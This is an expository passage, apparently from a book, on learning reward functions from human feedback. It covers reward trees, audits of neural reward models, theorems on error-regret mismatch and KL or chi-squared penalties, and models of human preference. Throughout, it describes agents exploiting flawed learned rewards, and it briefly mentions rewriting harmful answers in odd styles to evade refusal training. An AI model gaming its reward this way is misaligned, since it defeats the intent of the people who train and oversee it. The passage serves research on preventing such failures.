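In the human-labelled RoboCar run, the car sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes seemed only to be holding its vertical position on the map. Both behaviours can be explained by the tree, which gives the highest reward for being within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller positive reward for being within 5.84 units. Farther out, it penalises the car for leaving a corridor between the vertical positions −1.64 and 1.68. Inside the corridor, it rewards the car for facing more than about 123 degrees away from the goal.

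Both oddities come from the pilot's trajectories. The car always starts at the centre of the map facing right, so it reaches goals on the right most easily, and most successful cars drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. Successful cars also often turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and spent many steps stuck against an obstacle. Every step of a trajectory gets an equal share of the credit, so driving along the corridor or turning away from the goal got as much credit as reaching it. This is causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies good behaviour for what makes it good. The human-labelled FoodLava run had a similar fault. Most trajectories that reached the top third of the maze went on to the food, so the tree gave a large reward to the whole top third, and the agent had no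 reason to go further.

By about episode 50, the RoboCar agent had learned to avoid the two regions with negative reward, which cut short its exploration. Its visits to the goal region peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. Episodes 950 and 975 were both in its top tenth by learned reward, but the car collected the rewards for approaching and reaching the goal in episode 950 and drove straight ahead with the goal behind it in episode 975.

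The bias in the pilot's data can't be the whole explanation, because oracle labels on the same pilot trajectories produced a RoboCar policy as fit as the pilot. Bewley and Lecue suspect that the human participants penalised contact with obstacles inconsistently, which would explain why the tree has no test for contact. Unlike the oracle run, the survey also drew its pairs at random instead of choosing them optimistically, because the algorithm didn't build a tree until all the answers were in. The experiment can't separate the effect of inconsistent labels from the effect of random pairs.

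### Freezing the reward too early

The only participant in the online runs with human labels was one of the authors. In FoodLava and LunarLander, the experimenters at first froze the tree after 100 episodes. The agent soon reached a high learned reward and kept it, but its fitness gradually fell after the freeze. The reward error was therefore growing without any visible sign in the learned reward.

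The trees show which flaws in the learned rewards the agents exploited. In FoodLava, the most rewarding region was a little larger than the food area, and the agent sometimes stopped at the edge of that region. In LunarLander, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, so the agent came down fast, and the landing counted as a crash under the hidden reward. Both learned rewards were good enough to guide a policy early in training, but further training on them made the policy worse.

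In a second attempt, the experimenters kept the same number of labels but froze the tree later, at episode 300 of 400 in FoodLava and episode 190 of 200 in LunarLander. The labelling schedule makes each batch larger than the last, and every pair must include a trajectory from the latest ten episodes. Freezing at episode 100 had limited all 600 comparisons to behaviour from the first 100 episodes. With the freeze at episode 300, the schedule's formula puts only about 66 comparisons in that period and more than 530 after it, so the participant could penalise new faults as they appeared.

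Fitness in both tasks then nearly matched the pilot agent's, with no late decline. The region of highest reward in FoodLava shrank to fit inside the food area. The LunarLander tree now rewarded a slow descent and penalised downward speeds above 0.55, so the craft braked as it neared the ground.

The evidence is thin because there was only one run of each kind and the participant had seen the first attempts fail. The second LunarLander run had only ten episodes left after the freeze, so fitness had little time to fall. The FoodLava result is stronger because 100 episodes remained after the freeze.

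### Whether reading the reward helps

Bewley and Lecue's diagnoses are convincing, but they knew the hidden reward, and the fitness curves had already shown them which runs had failed. The survey participants never saw a tree. More comparisons of clips fixed the failures in FoodLava and LunarLander, without anyone having to edit the reward by hand. The experiments show that a tree can explain a known failure, but not whether a reader could have predicted it.

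Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, came closer to testing this. In their trees, each test sends a state left or right with some probability, so ordinary gradient descent can fit the whole tree at once. One of their tasks was CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole without running off a short track. The comparisons came from random behaviour, in which the pole usually falls long before the cart reaches the edge. The resulting tree had three tests, mostly of the pole's angle, and no clear boundary for the cart's position.

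The flaw was visible in the tree before policy training. Ordinary testing would have missed it, because a policy trained on the tree balanced the pole for all 200 steps from the usual starting point. When the cart started near the edge of the track, that policy averaged about 8 steps in the permitted range, while a policy trained on the true reward averaged 172. A neural-network reward fitted to the same comparisons led to the same failure, but the flaw was not visible in advance.

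The video game Beam Rider was a less contrived case. Kalra and Brown looked at the screens that each test sent most strongly to the left or right, and found that the tree gave no reward for the yellow flash that follows a hit on an enemy ship, apparently because a yellow flash also follows the loss of a life. The agents they trained moved to one side of the screen and never fired.

Reading a reward tree this way depends on what the reader already knows. Kalra and Brown knew that their CartPole data was biased and that the tree should include a test of position. A missing test is harder to notice than a strange one. Even a reward that is easy to read doesn't show how a policy trained on it will behave. The experts in the hungry–thirsty study wrote rewards of just four numbers, and more than half of those rewards failed to encode the task.

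### From four tasks to jet aircraft

Bewley later tested reward trees in a harder setting, a flight simulator. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) and *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) both report these experiments. An agent had to join another jet's flight path, chase a jet that turned erratically, or approach a runway. Engineers helped choose 30 features for the tests, such as altitude, distance and roll angle.

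The researchers revised the algorithm to estimate each trajectory's fitness with the Bradley–Terry model, which made little difference to the result. When growing the tree, they now choose the split that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, whereas the old rule only reduced variation in the estimated fitness. They use the same count to decide how far to prune. They also regrow the tree from scratch at each update, because extending the existing tree had locked in poor early splits.

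They gave each method 1,000 oracle comparisons over 200 episodes and repeated each run ten times. Their measure is the oracle return that a policy loses by training on the learned reward instead of the oracle's own, as a share of what a random policy loses. A score of 0 means no loss, and a score of 1 means no better than random. The medians were:

| Task | Neural-network reward | Tree, new splitting rule | Tree, original rule |
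|---|---|---|---|
| Join a flight path | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Policies trained on tree rewards did slightly worse than those trained on neural network rewards in two tasks, and noticeably worse in the first, where the oracle's reward was a simple weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Both kinds of reward still worked well with a quarter of the labels, or with up to about 20 per cent of the labels wrong. In two of the tasks, trees with the new rule predicted the comparisons better than the neural networks did but still produced slightly worse policies, so the labelling loss was an unreliable guide to how good a policy the reward would produce.

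The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for Bewley and colleagues to go through one leaf by leaf. The oracle for the chase task set 20 as the ideal distance from the other jet and heavily penalized altitudes below 50. The best tree had 17 leaves and a split at an altitude of 50, and agents trained on it flew below that altitude in only 8 of 500 flights. Its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it could not distinguish the ideal distance from twice that distance.

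The tree also contained features that the oracle ignores, such as the jets' closing speed. Its policies scored slightly higher than policies trained directly on the oracle's reward. The extra tests may have helped the agent learn, much as the penalty for thirst did in the gridworld. A reader comparing R with F would still mark them as an error, because they look like causal confusion.

Bewley and colleagues could also trace a reward back to the labels behind it. The low reward below an altitude of 50 was based on 30 time steps from four flights. These flights were compared 49 times with flights that visited the neighbouring region, and the oracle preferred the latter every time. Another leaf held a single time step, from one of the best flights, at which the jet was too far from its target to deserve the credit it received. A neural network has no comparable record of where its rewards come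 from. However, an oracle supplied every label, and the study did not have pilots read the trees.

Reward trees become harder to read as tasks grow. Kalra and Brown could read a tree with three tests for a gridworld of handwritten digits, but they found one with 15 tests hard to interpret. On two Atari games, their best results came from averaging the rewards of all the leaves, which loses the short chain of decisions that made the tree readable. Even then, the trees did much worse than a neural network. On Breakout, the average over the middle half of the runs was 29 for the best tree and 49 for the network, and on Beam Rider it was 95 and 255.

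### Explaining neural reward models

The original reward trees need inputs with meaningful names, such as altitude. The raw text of a chatbot's answer has none, so researchers working on language have mostly left the reward model unchanged and tried to explain it from outside.

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) started with pairs of answers that a reward model had scored. For each of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, they had GPT-4o rewrite the preferred answer to be worse on that attribute and the other answer to be better on it. If a rewrite reversed the model's choice, the attribute mattered to that choice. The share of reversals over many pairs measures how sensitive the model is to each attribute.

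In one test, two reward models with the same architecture preferred an answer that withheld a private phone number. Rewrites of the answers showed that one model responded mainly to manner and helpfulness, while the other, which had trained on data about harmful requests, responded to sensitive content. In another test, a user asked about betting on dog fights. Making the good answer disrespectful to the user, or adding false information to it, raised its score. Two larger models with 8 billion parameters also preferred disrespectful rewrites.

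The method covers only attributes somebody has listed, and it often finds no reversal, especially for long answers. On a dataset with answers of about 800 words, it found reversals for both answers in only a third of the pairs.

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, did not use the list. Their program, Obj-Disco, uses copies of a language model saved at successive stages of its training on a reward. A second language model reads how the answers changed, concentrating on prompts where the objectives found so far predict the reward worst, and proposes a new objective in plain words. The program keeps the objective that most improves the prediction, uses other language models to check that its description can be applied consistently, and repeats. The result is a short weighted list of objectives, which is more like a reward tree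 than a set of examples.

To test the lists, Chen and colleagues trained new policies on them and scored these policies with the original reward. The new policies reached over 90 per cent of the score of policies trained on the original reward. This percentage measures how well the lists stand in for R but gives no information about F. With an ordinary reward model, it also depends on the arbitrary zero point. For example, average scores of 4 and 5 give a ratio of 80 per cent, but adding 100 to both raises it to 99 per cent.

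In the safety test, which is more informative, Chen and colleagues used a public reward model intended to promote helpfulness. Obj-Disco listed a misaligned objective, such as greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts, in 58.8 per cent of 34 trials. A fixed list of 15 handwritten objectives did so in 44.1 per cent, and asking a language model to infer objectives from a random sample of answers never did. An auditor who ran Obj-Disco once would have had about a four in ten chance of finding no misaligned objective. Obj-Disco also needs a finished training run, so it can't give the early warning that Kalra and Brown got from a small tree.

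Chen and colleagues showed people outside their team examples of how answers had changed during training and asked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. With examples chosen by Obj-Disco, people were right 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

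## Why a reward model with low test error can still train a bad policy

As the flight-simulator experiments showed, a reward that predicts comparisons better does not always train a better policy. Theorists have worked out how much fitness a policy can lose even when the reward model's test error is low, and how low the error must be to keep that loss small.

### Regret in three parts

The regret of a trained policy is the fitness lost by using it in place of the best available policy. Write F(π) for the average fitness of a policy's behaviour and R(π) for its expected learned reward. Adding and subtracting the learned rewards of both policies gives

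regret = F(best) − F(trained)
= [F(best) − R(best)] + [R(best) − R(trained)] + [R(trained) − F(trained)]

The first bracket is how much R underrates the best policy, the second is how much more learned reward the best policy earns than the trained one, and the third is how much R overrates the trained policy (its reward error). If training succeeds, no policy earns more learned reward than the trained one, so the second bracket is zero or negative and any regret comes from the other two. By contrast, all the regret of the hungry–thirsty agent that learned from a plain copy of fitness was in the second bracket.

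Offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, has a similar split between the error on the trained policy and the error on the best policy. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) uses the term "spurious correlation" for the error on the trained policy. The program chooses that policy using faulty estimates, so it tends to choose behaviour that the estimates overrate. The best policy doesn't depend on the estimates, so this selection doesn't bias the error on it upward.

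### From test error to regret

Let the test error be the average size of R − F over the label distribution, ignoring the sign. The reward error of a policy averages the same differences with different weights. If a behaviour has probability D in the labels and P under the policy, its error counts P/D times as heavily for the policy as it did in the test. Therefore

reward error of a policy ≤ test error × the largest ratio P/D

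R's underrating of the best policy obeys the same limit, with the best policy's own ratio.

Suppose one behaviour makes up 0.1 per cent of the labels and has F = 0 but R = 10. Everywhere else R equals F, and the best behaviour scores 8. The test error is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which looks superb on a scale that runs up to 8. But a policy that maximises R produces the bad behaviour every time. Its probability ratio is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, so the limit on its reward error is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the actual reward error is 10. The regret is

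0 − 2 + 10 = 8

which is all the fitness there was to lose. R doesn't underrate the best policy at all, and the best policy trails by 2 points in learned reward.

A smaller test error would have prevented this. For R to rank a behaviour with fitness 0 above one with fitness 8, its errors on the two must add up to at least 8. The test error is smallest when all of that error is on the rare behaviour, which gives 0.001 × 8 = 0.008. Any R with a test error below 0.008 would therefore have ranked the two correctly. The same argument shows that, for any task with a single prompt and a single answer, regret is at most the test error divided by the probability of the rarest behaviour in the labels.

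### Error-regret mismatch

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to tasks with many steps and uses it to define safe data. In the paper, error-regret mismatch means that a reward model has low error on its training distribution but its optimal policy has high regret.

Their definition fixes an allowed error ε and a regret limit L. They measure test error as a share of the range of F, and regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, so regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A label distribution is safe if, for every reward model with test error at most ε, every policy that is optimal for that model has regret below L. If even one such model has an optimal policy with regret of L or more, the distribution is unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. In the example above,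 the test error is 0.01 / 8 = 0.00125 and the regret is 1.

Their positive theorem covers every label distribution that gives some probability to every possible action in every possible situation. For any regret limit above zero, there is an ε small enough to make such a distribution safe. As the error shrinks towards zero, R has to approach F everywhere, and eventually the two have the same best policies. The theorem comes with a sufficient value:

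ε < (1/√2) × (1 − γ) × (range of F over policies / range of F over single steps) × (smallest label probability) × L

γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The two factors in the middle multiply to at most 1, so the formula never allows an ε above about 0.7 times the smallest label probability times L. With a smallest probability of 0.1 per cent and a regret limit L of 0.5, that is 0.00035, and the error of R in the example was more than three times as large. Fluri and colleagues also prove that the limit on ε can't be raised by more than a factor of √2.

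The guarantee is useless for language because the smallest label probability is so small. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token answers, so the rarest has a label probability of at most one in 10^470. No feasible amount of training data would bring the error below that.

The negative theorem fixes ε and L before the label distribution. A distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and all the behaviours it produces together make up less than a share ε of the labels. In the proof, R equals F except on those behaviours, where R is slightly above the highest value of F. The test error stays below ε because the behaviours are rare, and the bad policy is optimal for R. If the allowed error is 1 per cent of the range of F, any sufficiently bad policy whose behaviours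 make up less than 1 per cent of the labels makes the distribution unsafe.

In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Annotators reward refusals and penalise helpful answers to such requests. But a harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some of these styles will hardly ever appear in the labelled data, so R can score one of them far too highly with almost no increase in test error.

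With enough such styles, no label distribution is safe. If there are 100 bad policies whose behaviours don't overlap, at least one of them must have 1 per cent of the labels or less. More generally, 1/ε such policies make every distribution unsafe for an allowed error of ε. Collecting different labels with the same allowed error can therefore change which failure is possible, but it can't remove them all.

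For training without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues also found the exact condition for safety, a set of linear inequalities in the label probabilities. The coefficients depend on F and on how the environment works, so nobody can compute them outside toy problems.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) make the same argument about simulators that are learned from data and then used to train a policy, in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*. A simulator can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event, which a policy can learn to trigger repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the policy with the largest gap between simulated and real performance. For a reward model, this would mean minimising the largest reward error of any policy instead of the average error over the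 labels. This is difficult because finding that policy requires knowing F far outside the labelled data.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

The theorems for training with a penalty follow the same pattern as those for training without one.

If the labels cover every behaviour and the reference policy is not already the best policy under F with the penalty included, a small enough test error guarantees that the trained policy has less regret than the reference policy. But for any fixed penalty and any allowed error, a label distribution is still unsafe if the worst policy's behaviours are rare enough in it. They have to be rarer than they would without the penalty, because R on the bad behaviour must now be high enough to outweigh the penalty as well as the best behaviour, and raising it adds to the test error.

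Fluri and colleagues prove a separate version of this result for standard RLHF, where the labels are Bradley–Terry comparisons of answers from the reference policy and training includes a KL penalty. The labels are unsafe if every prompt has at least one low-fitness answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

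The formula for the optimal penalised policy shows why the KL penalty doesn't help more. With β = 1, that policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^R and rescales. Suppose a worthless answer has a reference probability of one in a million and R = 24. For every other answer, R equals F and is at most 8. Before rescaling, the worthless answer's weight is 0.000001 × e^24, or about 26,500, and the other answers together weigh at most e^8, or about 2,980. The optimal policy therefore gives the worthless answer at least about 90 per cent of the time. Yet the test error is 24 × 0.000001 = 0.000024, about 400 times smaller than in the earlier example.

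Making the answer a thousand times rarer raises the R it needs by only 7 points, to 31, but cuts the test error by a factor of more than 700, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of the rarity while the test error shrinks roughly in proportion to it. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the evaluation of R under a KL penalty as a prediction problem with exponential weights, so errors count most where R is highest.

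*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome can be even worse when the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Some policies then have arbitrarily high learned reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, but no more fitness than the reference policy has. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output whose value R greatly overestimates.

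For instance, suppose an answer has a reference probability of one in a million and R = 1,000. A policy that gives this answer 1 per cent of the time and otherwise copies the reference policy gains about 10 points of learned reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. The modest β = 2 policy in the chatbot example improved fitness with a larger KL divergence, 0.37.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises fitness without limit if fitness and error are independent, both have light tails, and fitness has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. They also tested two public reward models on random text and on text from a chatbot, and most of the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. When they searched directly for text that one of the models overrated, they found only small rewards on extremely improbable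 text. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have needed a KL divergence of more than 13 to gain about 0.02 points. Two models are a small sample, but heavy-tailed error seems possible rather than typical in reward models.

### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced the test error with a correlation and the KL divergence with a stricter measure of distance. Let r be the correlation between R and F over the behaviour of the reference policy, and assume that r is above zero. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the trained policy's behaviour, of the probability ratio between the trained and the reference policy, minus 1. A divergence of 1 means that the things the trained policy does are on average twice as likely as they were before, and a divergence of 4 means five times as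 likely. Their theorem is

gain in F ≥ (1/r) × [gain in R − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in units of the standard deviation of F or R under that policy. The theorem requires the reference policy to give nonzero probability to everything the trained policy might do.

The proof standardizes R and F to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The leftover part of R, R − rF, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So the leftover part can account for at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) of the gain in R, and the rest must come from F.

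If r = 0.8 and R rises by 1 standard deviation, F must rise by at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.5 standard deviations at a divergence of 1. At a divergence of 4, the lower bound is 1.25 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.25, so it no longer rules out a fall in F for the same rise in R.

For the chatbot policies from the beginning, the theorem gives the figures below, with every gain measured in standard deviations. Under the reference policy, R has a standard deviation of 1.462, F has a standard deviation of 1.385, and their correlation is 0.882.

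| Policy | Gain in R | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed gain in F | Actual gain in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty with β = 2 | 0.95 | 1.15 | at least 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Always plain | 1.40 | 2.33 | at least 0.76 | 1.52 |
| Trained on R | 3.24 | 80.0 | at least −1.11 | −1.08 |

The policy with the largest gain in R can end up worse than the reference policy even at a correlation of 0.88, which most people who build reward models would consider good. Ranking the three policies by the guarantee puts them in the correct order, unlike ranking them by R.

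The largest gain in F that the theorem can guarantee shrinks as r falls, despite the factor 1/r, because the gain in R can never exceed √χ². At r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain is at most half of √χ². For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct a task in which some policy improves on the reference policy in both R and F, but the theorem can't guarantee that any policy improves F.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the worst F consistent with a given r, which tightens the bound. In the illustration with r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at a divergence of 1, but only from −0.25 to −0.24 at a divergence of 4.

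### Testing the penalty

The theorem suggests training a policy to maximise R minus a multiple of √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in five settings where they had a second reward to stand in for F. In a traffic simulator, R was the average speed of all cars and F was based on commuting time. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to stop on the slip road and block it, so traffic on the motorway moved faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In the glucose task, which involved dosing insulin, R prioritised the cost of the insulin. For the language model, R was a reward model with 70 million parameters and F was one with 8 billion.

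The table shows the median F over five runs at the best strength of each penalty. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
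| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five tasks, training without a penalty made the policy worse than the reference policy, while training with the chi-squared penalty made it better. In the pandemic task, however, training with the penalty achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

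Much of the advantage over the usual KL penalty comes from penalizing differences in the states a policy reaches as well as in its actions. A penalty on actions alone compares what two policies do in the same situation. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost identical to the reference policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions alone can't guarantee an improvement in F, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared.

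For a chatbot that answers one prompt with one text, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the choice of divergence matters. The best KL result was nearly as good as the best chi-squared result, but it was harder to find. The chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy at five neighbouring strengths spanning a hundredfold range, and the KL penalty at only two, about a factor of three apart. A separate language model also compared the trained policies' answers with the reference policy's. The chi-squared policies won between 52 and 54 per cent of the comparisons in each of the five runs. The KL policies won 51.5 per cent in the median run but only 12 per cent in the worst.

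The experimenters used F to choose the best strength for each penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng object that this is impossible in a real application, where F is unknown. Their own method chooses r by searching over several values and scoring each policy by its worst-case fitness. This avoids using F, but the worst case depends on the r they assume, and they acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case to trust. They also found that policies from the earlier method still visited situations the reference policy never reached, where the theorem gives no guarantee. This happened because the network that estimates the probability ratios had received too little training.

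Another weakness of the language-model test was that it had no policy trained on F for comparison. Laidlaw and colleagues left this out because they found that the larger reward model could also be exploited with enough optimisation.

### Where practice departs from the theorems

The test error in these theorems is the gap between R and F, which pairwise choices don't reveal. Tang, Chen and He (2026) make this point about their own bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Under that bound, a policy's reward error is at most the root-mean-square error of R on the labels times √(1 + χ²), where χ² now compares the policy with the label distribution. In the example with the rare behaviour, the root-mean-square error is 0.316 and √(1 + χ²) is 31.6, so the bound is 10, which again equals the actual reward error. These numbers are easy to calculate when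 F is known. With real annotators, a low loss shows only that R predicts their choices, which may themselves contain errors.

The prompts people send can also differ from those in the labeled data. Tang and colleagues show that new prompts and new answers each amplify the reward model's error, and that the two factors multiply. If each factor is 3, the error can be nine times as large as on the labeled data.

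The negative theorems depend most on the assumption that R may be any function with a low test error. In practice, a neural network carries over what it has learned from common answers to similar rare ones, so it may well penalise a harmful answer with cat emojis because it penalises the same answer with spaces. Lukas Fluri accepts that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how many real failures come from this mechanism. He describes the results as weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses, and as one possible explanation for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions. That is a fair reading, because the theorems prove that a low test error doesn't guarantee a good policy but don't establish how often the policy turns out bad. Experiments can measure that, such as those that train a policy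 against a small reward model and track its fitness with a large one.

The theorems also assume that training finds the optimal policy for R. Real training stops earlier, which can help, because a policy that never tries the rare behaviour that R overrates can't exploit it.

The correlation guarantee requires less. Annotators could estimate r by carefully rating a sample of the reference policy's outputs, which already exist before training. Keeping the chi-squared divergence small is harder, because it is at least e^KL − 1, and the KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. If the KL divergence averages 0.05 per token, it reaches 10 over 200 tokens, and the chi-squared divergence is then at least 22,000. With r = 0.8, R would have to rise by more than 89 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain in fitness.

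## Human labels that report something other than fitness

R can be wrong about behaviour that rarely appears in the labels, which is the failure that the theorems on test error address. R can also be wrong about behaviour that the labels cover thoroughly, because a label only records which clip or answer a person chose. That choice depends partly on fitness, but also on what the person expects to happen next, what they can see and how an answer makes them feel. A reward that predicts these choices perfectly carries all of these influences into training.

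### Paying for progress again and again

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a reward that perfectly fits sensible labels leads to the worst possible policy. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which they pursue as a means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. The paper's example has three states, and at each step the agent chooses to move or stay.

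| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

M is a large reward. Because ε is a small probability, the agent usually waits a long time in the common state before it gets another chance at M. A policy's fitness is its average true reward per step over a long run.

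If ε = 0.1 and M = 10, an agent that always moves spends on average ten steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 10 − 1 = 9 over those 12 steps, or 0.75 per step, which is the highest average any policy can reach. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever gets the lowest possible average, −1 per step.

Now suppose people compare one-step clips that begin in the same state, and judge each clip by its reward plus the value of the state where it ends. The value of a state is the extra long-run reward that the best policy gets from being there instead of in the common state. Being at the instrumental goal saves an average wait of ten steps, each worth 0.75, so its value is 7.5. The terminal goal gives a reward of 10 but takes one step, so its value is 10 − 0.75 = 9.25.

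The standard Bradley–Terry fit assumes that people judge a clip only by the sum of its rewards. Two clips that begin in the same state differ only in where they end, so the fit assigns the end state's value as its reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons linking all the states, the fitted reward R equals the value up to a constant. R is therefore 0 in the common state, 7.5 at the instrumental goal and 9.25 at the terminal goal.

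This R predicts the labels perfectly. For example, when an agent is at the instrumental goal, people choose the clip in which it moves on, rather than the one in which it stays, with probability 0.85, and R predicts that probability from the gap of 1.75. The labels are also sensible, because in every comparison people choose the right move more often than the wrong one.

A policy trained on R nevertheless stays at the instrumental goal, where it collects 7.5 on every step. Moving on would earn 9.25 once, followed by about ten steps at zero, so a full round would earn 16.75 in 12 steps.

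| Policy | Expected R | Reward error | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 7.50 | 8.50 | −1.00 |

The instrumental goal is valuable because of the reward an agent can get later, and the agent must leave the goal to get it. The learned reward R gives the agent the goal's full value at every step it stays there, so the agent loses reward by leaving.

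The labels still contain the information needed to recover the true reward. Subtracting the average R of the next state under the best policy from R in each state gives 0 − 0.1 × 7.5 = −0.75 for the common state, 7.5 − 9.25 = −1.75 for the instrumental goal, and 9.25 for the terminal goal. These are the true rewards, each lowered by 0.75. The failure therefore comes from a wrong assumption about how people choose. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), describe a remedy he and Marklund proposed earlier, which adds the value of the end state to the choice model and learns the reward and the value together.

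This can also happen when R is a blend of true reward and value. With ε = 0.1 and M = 10, the blend produces the same bad policy once value makes up more than about 22 per cent of it. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, a little over 1 per cent is enough, even though the best policy averages 9.8 a step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

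A task can be vulnerable to labels that report something other than fitness when the agent can't return often to the states with high reward and can stay in promising states that give less reward than average. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both properties. The player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and the game ends once the level is complete. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely.

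Marklund and colleagues also imagine a therapy program for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns its reward from therapists' choices between transcripts. Treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward function gives reward for the first short success, the program can get that reward in every session, but it gets none from a cured patient, who stops coming. They accept that their definition of a blend is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. With longer clips, the standard fit recovers some mixture of reward and value instead of value alone.

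### What people compare when they compare clips

The three-state example depends on people looking beyond the rewards in a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested whether people do this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how much future reward its decisions gave up compared with the best possible decisions from the same starting point. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

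Participants in the experiment watched a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination paid $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Before watching, the participants learned these amounts and drove the van themselves, so the researchers knew the true reward. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

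The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for the model that adds up rewards and 0.69 for guessing. The gain is modest, since it raises the typical probability given to the actual choice from 54 to 57 per cent. There is stronger evidence from pairs of clips with the same difference in total reward, where people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of about 0.3.

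The choice of model also affected the trained policies. With small random samples of about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards fitted with the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often. With 181 or more preferences, both models always led to near-optimal policies. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons only to help the model that adds up rewards, and without that batch, policies trained on its rewards did worse than moving at random.

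The regret model can also identify a constant added to every step's reward, which ordinary comparisons can't. In a task that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. A model that adds up rewards predicts the same choices after this change, but regret changes because the best policy has changed.

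If two clips start in the same state and involve no chance, the clip with less regret also has the higher reward plus end value, because the value of the starting state is the same for both and cancels. The van experiment therefore supports the assumption Marklund and colleagues make about people, at least in a small game whose rules the participants had just learned.

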